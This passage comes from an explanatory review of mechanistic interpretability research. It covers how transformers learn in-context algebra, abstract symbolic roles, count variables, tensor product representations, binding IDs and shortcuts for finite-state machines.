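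| Fourier transform | The list is in the order of the operation | Gives a flat result in the wrong order | Excellent once the operation is known |
| SAE | Activations are sums of a few directions | Splits curves into pieces and omits the operation | Good for finding values, poor for relations between them |
| Straight-line steering | Points between two states are meaningful | Can pass through unrelated states | Useful for locating boundaries |
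| Steering along a curve | Neighbouring values lie on a smooth curve | Suggests a meaning for gaps that may have none | Useful when the values have neighbours |
| DAS with a rotation | A flat subspace holds the variable | Can connect unrelated directions, and misses nonlinear codes | Strong if transfer and deletion tests agree |
| DAS with a flexible map | Some reversible function isolates the variable | Can align even untrained networks | Weak without strict tests on new kinds of input |

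## Variables whose meaning is set by context

Networks that learn modular addition or permutations can store facts about each token in its embedding, because the token for 5 always means 5. But the meaning of many symbols depends on context. The letter x can stand for different numbers in different equations, but a transformer looks up the same embedding each time.

Suppose that a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and that "ab" means the sum of a and b modulo 3. If a is 0, then ab = b. If b is 0, then ab = a. If c is 0, then a and b are 1 and 2, so ab = c. Each answer is correct for two of the six possible orders, so a network that put each letter at a fixed angle on a circle, as in the Fourier solution for modular addition, would do no better than guessing. The embedding can still identify the letter, but the network has to get information about what the letter stands for from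 the rest of the sequence.

### Learning algebra within a sequence

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on a larger version of this problem. They built each sequence as follows:

1. Choose one or more groups at random, with at most 16 elements in total. The options are addition modulo 3 to 10 and the symmetries of a triangle, square or pentagon.
2. Randomly give each element its own symbol from a vocabulary of 16.
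3. Write 200 facts such as "kt = p", each stating the product of two elements of the same group.

The symbols keep their meanings within a sequence and get new meanings in the next. The main model has four layers, eight attention heads per layer, and activations with 1,024 entries.

By the end of a sequence, the model can answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on questions where the needed fact had not appeared earlier in either order. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect. The model needed more facts for larger groups.

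The model did about as well on three eight-element groups that it had never seen in training. Results on looser structures varied:

- A semigroup is associative but may lack an identity and inverses. With enough facts, accuracy was nearly perfect.
- In a quasigroup, the equations ax = b and ya = b always have exactly one solution, but the operation need not be associative. Accuracy never exceeded 50%.
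- A magma can have any operation at all. Accuracy was near zero, although no method could do better than guess if the operation is arbitrary.

### Five rules in a short sequence

Suppose a sequence contains these facts:

tm = k, pr = r, kk = m, kt = p, kr = t

They describe addition modulo 5, with p = 0, m = 1, t = 2, k = 3 and r = 4, but the model sees only the letters. Todd and colleagues proposed five rules that could answer the next question:

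| Question | Rule | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tm | Verbatim copying | The sequence contains tm = k | k |
| mt | Commutative copying | The sequence contains tm = k, and order often doesn't matter | k |
| kp | Identity recognition | pr = r, so p leaves other elements unchanged | k |
| km | Closure and cancellation | Every other letter in the group is ruled out | r |
| mr | Associativity | mr = (kk)r = k(kr) = kt | p |

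The fourth rule starts with the closure, the set of letters that have appeared in facts with k or m, which here is all five. In a group, combining k with two different elements gives two different results. Since kk = m, kt = p and kr = t, the answer to km can't be m, p or t. For the same reason, tm = k rules out k, which leaves only r.

None of these rules requires knowing which number a letter stands for, and the facts don't determine it. If we double every number modulo 5, we get p = 0, m = 2, t = 4, k = 1 and r = 3, and all five facts still hold.

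### How much the rules explain

Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each rule and measured how many questions it could answer. They applied the rules in the order above and credited each one only with questions that the earlier rules had left unsolved. They also tested the model on sequences designed for a particular rule. The shares below average over different numbers of facts:

| Rule | Share of all questions | Share when copying is impossible | Model's accuracy on sequences designed for the rule |
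|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 100% |
| Closure and cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| All rules | 90.4% | 84.7% | |
| Model's actual accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% | |

The closeness of the totals to the model's accuracy overstates how much the rules explain, because the model often fails on questions that need associativity. Without associativity, the other rules cover 67.8% of the questions where copying is impossible, well below the model's 87.3%. Partial elimination might account for some of the gap. For the question mr, cancellation eliminates r and t, so a guess among the remaining three letters would be right a third of the time. Such guesses could also produce part of the 60.2%.

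Accuracy on associative questions fell from 65% with five facts to 40% with 200. Across versions of the model that learned the task well, accuracy on these questions ranged from 52% to 88%, with no clear trend by size. An eight-layer version scored 99.4% on held-out questions but only 51.6% on associative ones, so a model can do the task almost perfectly without reliably using associativity.

The results on looser structures give mixed support to the rules. On quasigroup questions where cancellation leaves only one answer, accuracy reached 100% with about 50 facts. This is good evidence that the model applies cancellation even in structures that aren't groups. The success on semigroups is harder to explain, since semigroups guarantee associativity but not cancellation. The model may use associativity more than the targeted test suggests, or the semigroups in the test may have had other regularities.

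### Interventions on the algebra model

To find which attention heads were responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues took each head's output from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into a sequence where copying wasn't possible. They measured how much this raised the probability of the copied answer. One head in the last layer had an average effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same head was also the only one with a strong effect on commutative copying, at 0.48.

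This head finds the matching fact and promotes its answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the symmetry groups, reversing the order of the elements can change the result. When only the reversed fact was available there, the head's top choice was correct 32.5% of the time, but 97% of the time it was the symbol the head attended to most. When the researchers added a false copy of a fact, the head promoted the false answer alongside the true one.

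Identity recognition combines two effects. For the question kp, where p is the identity, one head raises the scores of both k and p. The copying head lowers the score of p, which leaves k as the answer. To test this, the researchers found a direction that separated questions containing the identity from questions without it. Adding this direction to the activations for 5,000 questions without the identity made the model answer with one of the question's own symbols 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left symbol look like the identity, the model answered with the right symbol in 96.1% of cases. When the false fact made the right symbol look like the identity, the model answered with the left symbol in 79.6% of cases.

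For closure and cancellation, they searched for one subspace that holds the set of possible answers and another that holds the eliminated ones. Suppose one sequence allows {a, b, c} and eliminates b and c, so its answer is a. Another allows {a, b, d} and eliminates a and b, so its answer is d. If we copy the first sequence's possible answers into the second, the model should answer c, which is wrong for both original sequences.

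A subspace of 16 dimensions, one per symbol, was enough to make such swaps work 99.9% of the time. The subspace for eliminated answers also worked almost perfectly when the researchers left out questions involving the identity. Success levelled off at about 75% when they included those questions, which suggests that the model handles the identity separately. At least two heads help build the eliminated set. One attends mainly to the answers to facts with the same left symbol as the question, the other to those with the same right symbol, and both lower the scores of the answers they attend to.

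This is strong evidence that the model combines two separate sets. It is less informative about how the model determines which symbols belong together, because the swaps take place in the last attention layer, just before the output. A subspace at the input to that layer controlled the set of possible answers only about 70% of the time.

The order in which the model learned these skills during training fits this account. It learned closure first, then copying, then cancellation and identity recognition at about the same time, and it improved on associative questions last. Todd and colleagues suggest that cancellation and identity recognition developed together because both work by lowering the scores of wrong answers.

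### Abstract rules in Llama 3

The algebra model was trained on nothing but variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3 70B, which learned from ordinary text. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an incomplete third:

cup road cup
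lamp fish lamp
tree song ...

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "tree". Under the pattern ABB, it would be "song". The model answered 95% of such questions correctly. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two. They pass on the position of the matching word instead of the word itself, which gives the third word the role A or B.
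2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict the role that should come next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the incomplete example and output it.

To separate a word from its role, the researchers compared examples such as "cup road cup" and "road cup cup", where the final "cup" is A in the first and B in the second. Copying activations between such prompts shifted the model's answer towards the other pattern. The effect appeared in early layers at the third word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as expected from the first two stages. To test the third stage, the researchers kept the pattern but swapped the two words in the incomplete example, which affected later layers.

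They also disabled heads, starting with those that had the strongest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the weakest heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result. The strongest heads therefore seem necessary, although each of these experiments used only 20 prompts.

Scores for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for heads that produce function vectors, which are activations that can carry a task, such as giving a word's opposite, from one prompt to another. The second stage is therefore probably a new explanation of known heads. The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Scores for these two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.13.

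The roles are also not fully abstract. The outputs of the heads in the first two stages were more similar when prompts shared words, so these outputs keep some information about the words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure, and suggest that this may explain why the content of a problem can affect a model's reasoning.

### When models learn abstract roles

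In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same two patterns to see what makes abstract roles emerge. They measured the average difference in activations between the patterns at the third word, then added it to the activations for new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this switched the answer to the one the other pattern requires.

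The flip rate was 98% when every word could play either role in training. It fell to nearly zero when each word always played the same role, although accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts stayed close to perfect. This supports the idea that fixed meanings let a network solve a task without a general rule. The flip rate also rose with more patterns and a larger vocabulary. With two patterns, it was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% for 500 or more. With ten patterns, 100 words were enough to reach 95%.

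Fixed roles don't always prevent generalisation, however. Li and Webb also tested networks on prompts that reversed the roles from training. Networks trained with fixed roles and a 100-word vocabulary failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies passed.

The flip rate also reached 100% in an MLP with no attention, so abstract roles don't depend on attention heads. Even in the transformers, Li and Webb found only the first of the three stages. These models seem to hold the two words of the incomplete example in separate subspaces and, when the pattern requires it, rotate them so that the output reads the right word. They seem to do this instead of using induction and retrieval heads. The evidence for the rotation comes from PCA plots and linear probes, so it is weaker than the evidence for the roles.

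### A count that is partly a symbol

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how networks track a count that no single token gives. Their networks read between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger, then had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstrations, followed by an end marker. For example, D D D T should be followed by R R R and the end marker. A program could solve this task by counting up during the demonstrations and back down to zero during the responses, or by counting the two separately and stopping when the totals match.

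The researchers first studied recurrent networks, which carry one activation vector from step to step. They used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that holds the count. If a network has two responses left to produce, replacing its count with a count of five from another sequence should make it produce five more. When demonstrations and responses used different tokens, the program with a single count variable fitted best. The networks had developed something like a number variable, although they were never given numbers as input.

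The variable was less reliable than one in a computer program, which stores 17 as accurately as 2. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded, or symbol-like. The training data for both the networks and the search contained more small counts than large ones, which may explain some of this effect. The count was also spread over many neurons. In a network with 20 neurons, two closely tracked the count, but swapping their values had the expected effect only 39.9% of the time.

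When demonstrations and responses used the same token, rotations fitted both programs poorly. Even a program designed to match the observed activations reached only 58.1%. A more flexible linear map scored above 95% for both original programs, which is possible because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts. The linear map therefore lets researchers control the network's behaviour without showing which program it runs.

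Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. The researchers replaced the first layer's output at the latest position with one from another sequence. If that activation held a running count, the transformer should have continued from the new count, but it kept to the original in 96.4% of cases. It seems to recompute the difference at every step, adding a value for each demonstration token and subtracting a value for each response token. Swapping these per-token values worked in 80.0% of cases. This rose to 93.5% in transformers trained with filler tokens, which prevented them from inferring the count from a token's position.

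Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs another attention layer for each step of a running count, because attention can pass an updated count forward only once per layer. Two layers therefore aren't enough to count to 20 this way, although a transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results as tokens.

### What "symbolic" can mean

Todd and colleagues at first contrasted symbolic strategies with the geometric ones in networks whose tokens have fixed meanings. In their 2026 abstract, they claim only that strategies depend on the task and that models can develop symbolic mechanisms. The weaker claim seems right, because the algebra model still computes with vectors. It uses two subspaces to promote and eliminate answers, and Li and Webb's models appear to apply a rule by rotation, which is as geometric as adding angles on a circle.

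If we swap two letters throughout an algebra sequence, the right answer should change only by the same swap. We can call a mechanism symbolic if its answers change this way under any renaming of the letters. The model can't pass this test by memorising each case, since there are about 20 trillion ways to rearrange 16 letters. A network whose symbols have fixed meanings need not pass, because swapping the tokens for 3 and 5 changes the question.

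The geometry also plays a different role than in modular addition, where the numbers' positions on a circle reflect the operation. In the algebra model's subspace of possible answers, the directions for different letters are nearly perpendicular. This keeps the letters distinct but carries no information about their products, so the representation is symbolic but not algebraic.

Even if the letters' meanings change, a model could still arrange them algebraically, such as around a circle, after reading enough facts. In the steering experiment on a 5 × 5 grid, Llama 3.1 8B had picked up the arrangement of unrelated words just from reading a random walk between them. The algebra model might do something similar to some extent, since the five rules don't explain all of its accuracy.

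Whether a network is symbolic also depends on the level of description. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish the problem a system solves from the steps and representations it uses. They argue that symbols are useful for describing the problem, but that symbol-like behaviour is no longer good evidence of symbolic steps, because neural networks now show it too. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that symbols are central to how networks compute, but that networks implement symbol systems only approximately.

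Researchers can separately swap the algebra model's sets of possible and eliminated answers, and the swaps have the effects that the rule predicts. This evidence goes beyond the model's behaviour and shows that closure and cancellation describe actual steps in its computation. So far, there is no comparable evidence that associativity describes a step in the computation as well as a property of the problem.

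## Symbol structures stored in vectors

To understand "cats chase dogs", a network has to keep track of who chases whom. Suppose it stores a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so "dogs chase cats" gets exactly the same vector:

cats + chase + dogs = dogs + chase + cats

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network must record which position each element fills as well as which elements are present. (The letters in the algebra task, whose meanings change with every sequence, pose a version of the same problem.)

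Adding a vector for each position doesn't show which word fills which position, because (cats + subject) + (dogs + object) equals (dogs + subject) + (cats + object). A network could instead learn a separate vector for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. This works, but it takes a very large number of vectors, and what the network learns about cats as subjects doesn't carry over to cats as objects.

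### Multiplying words by positions

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation (TPR) in 1987 and described it at greater length in 1990. In a TPR, the elements of a structure are called fillers and their positions are called roles. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written f ⊗ r, is a grid that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these grids.

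Take two words and two positions, leaving out the verb because it is the same in both sentences:

cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3)
subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

With semicolons between the rows of each grid, the two sentences become

cats chase dogs: [2, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 3] = [2, 1; 1, 3]
dogs chase cats: [1, 0; 3, 0] + [0, 2; 0, 1] = [1, 2; 3, 1]

The sentences now have different codes. We read out the subject of the first sentence by taking the dot product of each row with the subject vector (1, 0). The result is (2, 1), the vector for cats. This step is called unbinding.

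This readout fails if the position vectors aren't perpendicular. If the object's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the code for "cats chase dogs" is [2.6, 0.8; 2.8, 2.4]. Reading it with the subject vector gives (2.6, 2.8), which is cats plus 0.6 times dogs and is closer to dogs than to cats.

We can fix this by reading with a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject's position vector and 0 with the object's. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and it gives exactly (2, 1). Such vectors exist whenever the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. As the position vectors get closer to parallel, the readout vectors get longer and amplify noise more. If all positions have the same vector, the code is just a sum of words again.

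Real networks hold vectors of a fixed size instead of grids, so researchers usually add a final step:

code = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The matrix W and the vector b can stretch, rotate, shift and resize the grid, so even a simple TPR may look like an arbitrary list of numbers.

Each level of nesting in a structure multiplies the size of the grid. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels would need around ten million units. W can compress the grid, but then exact readout is no longer guaranteed.

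### Fitting the code to a network

Smolensky described how one could design a network to store symbols. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, asked whether ordinary recurrent networks learn such a code without being designed to. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to transformers and named it DISCOVER. It works as follows:

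1. Record the network's activations for many inputs.
2. Choose the fillers and roles, and write each input as a set of filler-role pairs.
3. Learn the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the TPR is as close as possible to the recorded activations. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. For new inputs, replace the network's activation with the TPR.
5. Let the network finish, and count how often it still produces the entire correct output.

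The third step fits the activations without using the network's output, so the last step is a fair test of whether the fit captured what the network uses.

One experiment used recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. Each network compresses the list into a single vector and writes the output from that vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues compared five ways of assigning roles in ten trained copies:

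| Roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Third from the end | 6 | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Both of the above | 21 | At least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | The same for every letter | 1 | Poor |

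Positions counted from the end work better for reversal, which makes sense. The failures show that a tensor product representation can't fit just any set of activations.

The researchers then tested four architectures on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. Bidirectional roles preserved more than 99% of outputs on average in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 97.3% in the other, which used a transformer whose decoder (the part that writes the output) could read only one vector. The researchers added this restriction because an ordinary transformer can keep each letter in a separate vector, which makes binding much easier. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where input order doesn't matter, even a bag of words worked fairly well.

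### Seven language models

In 2019, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues found that a bag of words accounted for most of what four sentence encoders represented, and that more complex structures accounted for only slightly more.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues returned to the question with seven open language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2. They studied the activation at the full stop, which can contain information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this activation, then gave the decoder the fitted TPR instead.

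For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the TPR preserved every output. For lists of three to five nouns, it worked about as well as the real activations. In more complex sentences, roles based on word order did better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

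On complex sentences, the decoder did better with the TPR than with the activations it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder's accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues conclude that the language model stores an imprecise version of a symbolic code, and that the TPR removes the noise. That is plausible, but the TPR is also built from the correct words and positions, so it can supply details of a sentence that the model's activation has lost. The improvement suggests that the decoder relies on TPR-like structure, but also shows that the TPR is not an exact copy of what the model stores.

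### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

A decoder trained by the researchers can't show what the language model itself uses. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore replaced activations inside GPT-OSS and let it answer. They did this in all 25 layers, at every token whose activation varied between prompts. There were six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
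- predicting the output of a short Python program
- making an active sentence passive
- changing a sentence from the past to the present tense
- turning a statement into a question

In the most successful scheme, the activation at each token stores that token and every earlier one. The roles depend on the task and combine the stored token's position with the position where it is stored. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation at "helped" stores "spy" in the role of a subject noun stored at the verb.

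With this scheme, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's on every task. Schemes in which each token stored only itself did worse, so a single activation seems to hold several filler-role pairs. Roles based only on word order did nearly as well on the three language tasks.

The arithmetic result also suggests that GPT-OSS can do the multiplication after the replaced tokens, while it produces the answer. Each term in the TPR depends on one token and its role, so the sum of the terms can't contain the product of two input numbers, yet the model still answered most problems correctly. The TPR describes only how the model stores the problem.

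### Moving an adjective

If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, we should be able to edit one pair and leave the others alone. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", one computes

new activation = old activation − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues made such edits in every layer and at every token that should store the word. When GPT-OSS then had to put the sentence into the present tense, it answered 98.0% of the time as if the adjective had moved. Moving a relative clause worked in 95.8% of cases, even though this could require the model to change a verb from singular to plural. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

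Editing only the affected token was almost as effective for replacing a word, but much less effective for moving one. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token and spread information about structure over several tokens.

Perhaps these edits just change a word's place in the sequence. To test this, the researchers paired edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar. In both of these sentences, "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth:

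- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched edit at most 7%. With relative clauses, the matching edit worked at least 98% of the time, but the mismatched edit worked up to 61% of the time. Grammatical role therefore matters in both cases, but word order probably has some effect with relative clauses.

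### Combinations missing from the fit

The TPR hypothesis claims first that an activation is a sum with one term per filler-role pair, and second that each term combines a reusable filler vector with a reusable role vector. The results so far mainly support the first claim, because a network with an unrelated vector for every pair would also produce such a sum. A TPR can imitate that network if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions.

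McCoy, Soulos and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting separate vectors. First, a language model would need a vector for every word in every position, which they consider implausible. Second, they fitted the TPR without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and tested whether it could still represent lists that contained them. If the pairs' vectors were unrelated, the fit would give no information about the missing ones.

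Even then, a guess might be right. If a list contains three missing pairs, the best strategy is to work out which three letters remain and put them into the three empty positions at random, which has a one in six chance of success. For n missing pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

When several pairs were missing, nearly all the list networks beat this baseline, all seven language models beat it in most layers, and GPT-OSS beat it on every task except arithmetic. In the examples used to tune the method, which had two missing pairs and a baseline of 50%, GPT-OSS scored 43% on arithmetic and at least 94% on the other five tasks.

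These results depend partly on a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in the fit. For three language models tested with five missing pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. Without the penalty, the fit can treat each pair separately, which would explain the difference.

To check that the test works, the researchers built two artificial encoders. One was a TPR with random filler and role vectors, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each filler-role pair. DISCOVER fitted both well on familiar pairs, but generalised to missing pairs only for the TPR. This is strong evidence that networks that pass the test reuse filler and role vectors to some extent.

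However, the missing pairs were left out only of the fit, and the networks themselves had seen similar combinations in training. Other research has found that networks often handle truly new combinations poorly. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word is an object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations that a network encounters.

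### Three objections

DISCOVER leaves the choice of roles to the researcher, who could try many schemes and report the one that fits. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues reply that a good fit isn't guaranteed, even with more roles, as the table shows. Earlier work also produced a version that learns the roles itself. These points make accidental fits unlikely, but a successful scheme may still contain distinctions the network doesn't make. For instance, bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that only counts from the left. The team acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have found the exact roles.

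The fits also cover a narrow range of inputs. The language experiments used sentences generated from templates and short word lists, and a simple program could solve any of the tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues chose such tasks so that they would know which elements and positions to expect. This is reasonable for a first test, but we can't infer from the results how much of a model's activation on ordinary text has this form.

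Other binding schemes may fit equally well. Holographic reduced representations, for instance, combine two vectors into one of the same size, which avoids the growing grid of a TPR. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues accept that DISCOVER can't distinguish these schemes, because all the major ones are special cases of a TPR followed by a suitable W. They claim only that networks use some scheme from this family, which binds vectors by multiplication and combines the results by addition.

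The family also includes codes that don't multiply fillers by roles. If each filler and role vector has an extra entry fixed at 1, the grid f ⊗ r also contains f and r themselves, so W can extract f + r. When an activation stores only one pair, a TPR can therefore fit it perfectly even if the network only adds a position vector to a word vector. The best evidence for multiplication comes from activations that must hold several pairs, such as the one at the full stop.

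### The Othello board in parts

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for the same structure in linear probes of OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations, although its input never includes the board. For each of the 64 squares, three directions indicate whether the square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece.

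These 192 directions don't show that squares and colours are separate things. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three colours (counting "empty" as a colour), and a map that turns an activation into a binding matrix B. It scores each combination by

score(square, colour) = rᵀ·B·f

With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for colours, this probe reached 99% accuracy, the same as the separate probes. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with the separate probes' 98,304. Some of those 98,304 are redundant, because adding one vector to all three directions for a square doesn't change which colour scores highest. Without this redundancy, the separate probes need only 65,536 parameters, so the new probe uses about 14% fewer.

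Lee and colleagues also compressed the separate probes with a standard method that ignores squares and colours. The compressed probes were only 85% accurate with the same number of parameters as the researchers' own probe. This supports the split into squares and colours, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained their own probe for accuracy and compressed the others only after training.

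The square vectors provide better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. To see how much of this pattern came from the method, the researchers replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards. Distance then explained 24% of the variance, so most of the pattern seems to come from OthelloGPT.

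Lee and colleagues could also change which legal moves the model predicted by editing a square's colour in the binding matrix. But editing with the separate probes worked about as well, so this result doesn't favour the new description. They say explicitly that they don't claim OthelloGPT computes tensor products or uses separate subspaces for squares and colours.

### One code behind several methods

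Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that TPRs explain why several interpretability methods work. They fitted TPRs to recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and to language and sentence-embedding models that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From each fit, they built versions of four methods:

- **Analogies.** Shortening the lists to three numbers, the code for 2 1 7 minus the code for 3 1 0 plus the code for 3 5 0 should equal the code for 2 5 7. In a TPR, everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in the second position.
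- **Linear probes.** Reading out a position is a linear operation, so one can calculate a probe's weights from the fitted vectors. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, including at positions where trained probes did badly.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** One can create a feature for each filler-role pair. These features explained 96% of the variance in the activations on average, slightly less than trained SAEs did.
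- **Activation patching.** Two prompts that differ only in their subject should have activations that differ by one filler-role term. Adding this calculated difference had almost exactly the same effects as copying the real activation, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models.

The second result was not guaranteed, because W often compresses the grid, for example from 4,096 numbers to 256 in one network, and so can't be reversed in general. Zhang and McCoy found that an approximate inverse works, perhaps because the grids occupy only a small part of the available space, but they have no firm explanation.

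The four methods are therefore consistent with a TPR, but most of the derivations require only that activations are sums with one term per pair. An analogy cancels in the same way even if actor-as-subject and actor-as-object have unrelated vectors. The patching experiment can't rule this out either, because its fits used 128 dimensions for 82 words and 4 dimensions for three positions, which is enough to give every pair its own independent vector. Zhang and McCoy also ran an exploratory test with missing pairs, and the fits generalised to them. That test is more direct evidence about whether the models reuse word and position vectors.

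### Matching tags on separate tokens

A transformer keeps an activation for every token, so it doesn't have to pack a whole structure into one vector. It can instead bind two words by adding matching tags to their activations. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call binding IDs. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in.

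They propose that the model stores the k-th name and the k-th country as

name + bₖ
country + cₖ

The vectors bₖ and cₖ are different, but both mark pair k. To find where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's. Addition is enough here because the two countries are in separate activations.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the two countries' tags without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 0% and 3%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the wrong country. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both cancelled the errors and returned accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

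The tags also do more than mark positions in the text. When the researchers altered the model's position information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, its answers hardly changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. Tags from one task also worked in others, though the mechanism was different in one question-answering task. The tags function as symbols, since any word can carry any tag, but they are not fully discrete. They form a continuous space, in which the model confuses nearby tags more easily.

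Later work revised this account. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that encodes whether an item came first, second or third in the text, and showed that changing this encoding changes which items the model treats as bound. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks. It found that order is a reliable cue for items near the beginning or end of a text but a vague one in the middle. Models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it was paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item.

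Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two pairs, and the DISCOVER experiments on language models used lists of at most five nouns. Inputs this short have little or no middle, so they may make position-based binding look more reliable than it is in longer texts.

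## Finite-state machines and discrete codes

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris" can bind the name to the city. If the text then says that Alice moves to Bangkok, the model has to update that binding. A finite-state machine is the simplest formal description of such updates. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input.

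Shuffling three cups is an example. Let L swap the left and middle cups, and let R swap the middle and right ones. Starting from the order ABC, the sequence L, R, L, R gives

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

The machine has six states, one for each ordering of the three objects. Each shuffle is a permutation, so following the machine means multiplying elements of the permutation group S₃ in sequence. Other machines give only a monoid, because some of their inputs have no inverse. A lamp's "off" button, for example, has no inverse because the lamp ends up off whether or not it was on before.

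### Shortcuts through a sequence

A recurrent network can follow a machine by storing the current state and updating it at every input. A transformer with 12 layers can't follow 100 shuffles this way if each layer makes one update, but it can work out the combined effect of several shuffles without using the starting order. L followed by R always moves the left cup to the right end, so L, R, L, R does this twice, turning ABC into BCA and then CAB. A network could combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ = 128.

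*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a "shortcut" as any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. The paper proves that every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length. Some machines need only a fixed number of layers. For example, one layer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s by using attention to add up the 1s and its MLP to convert the total to "odd" or "even".

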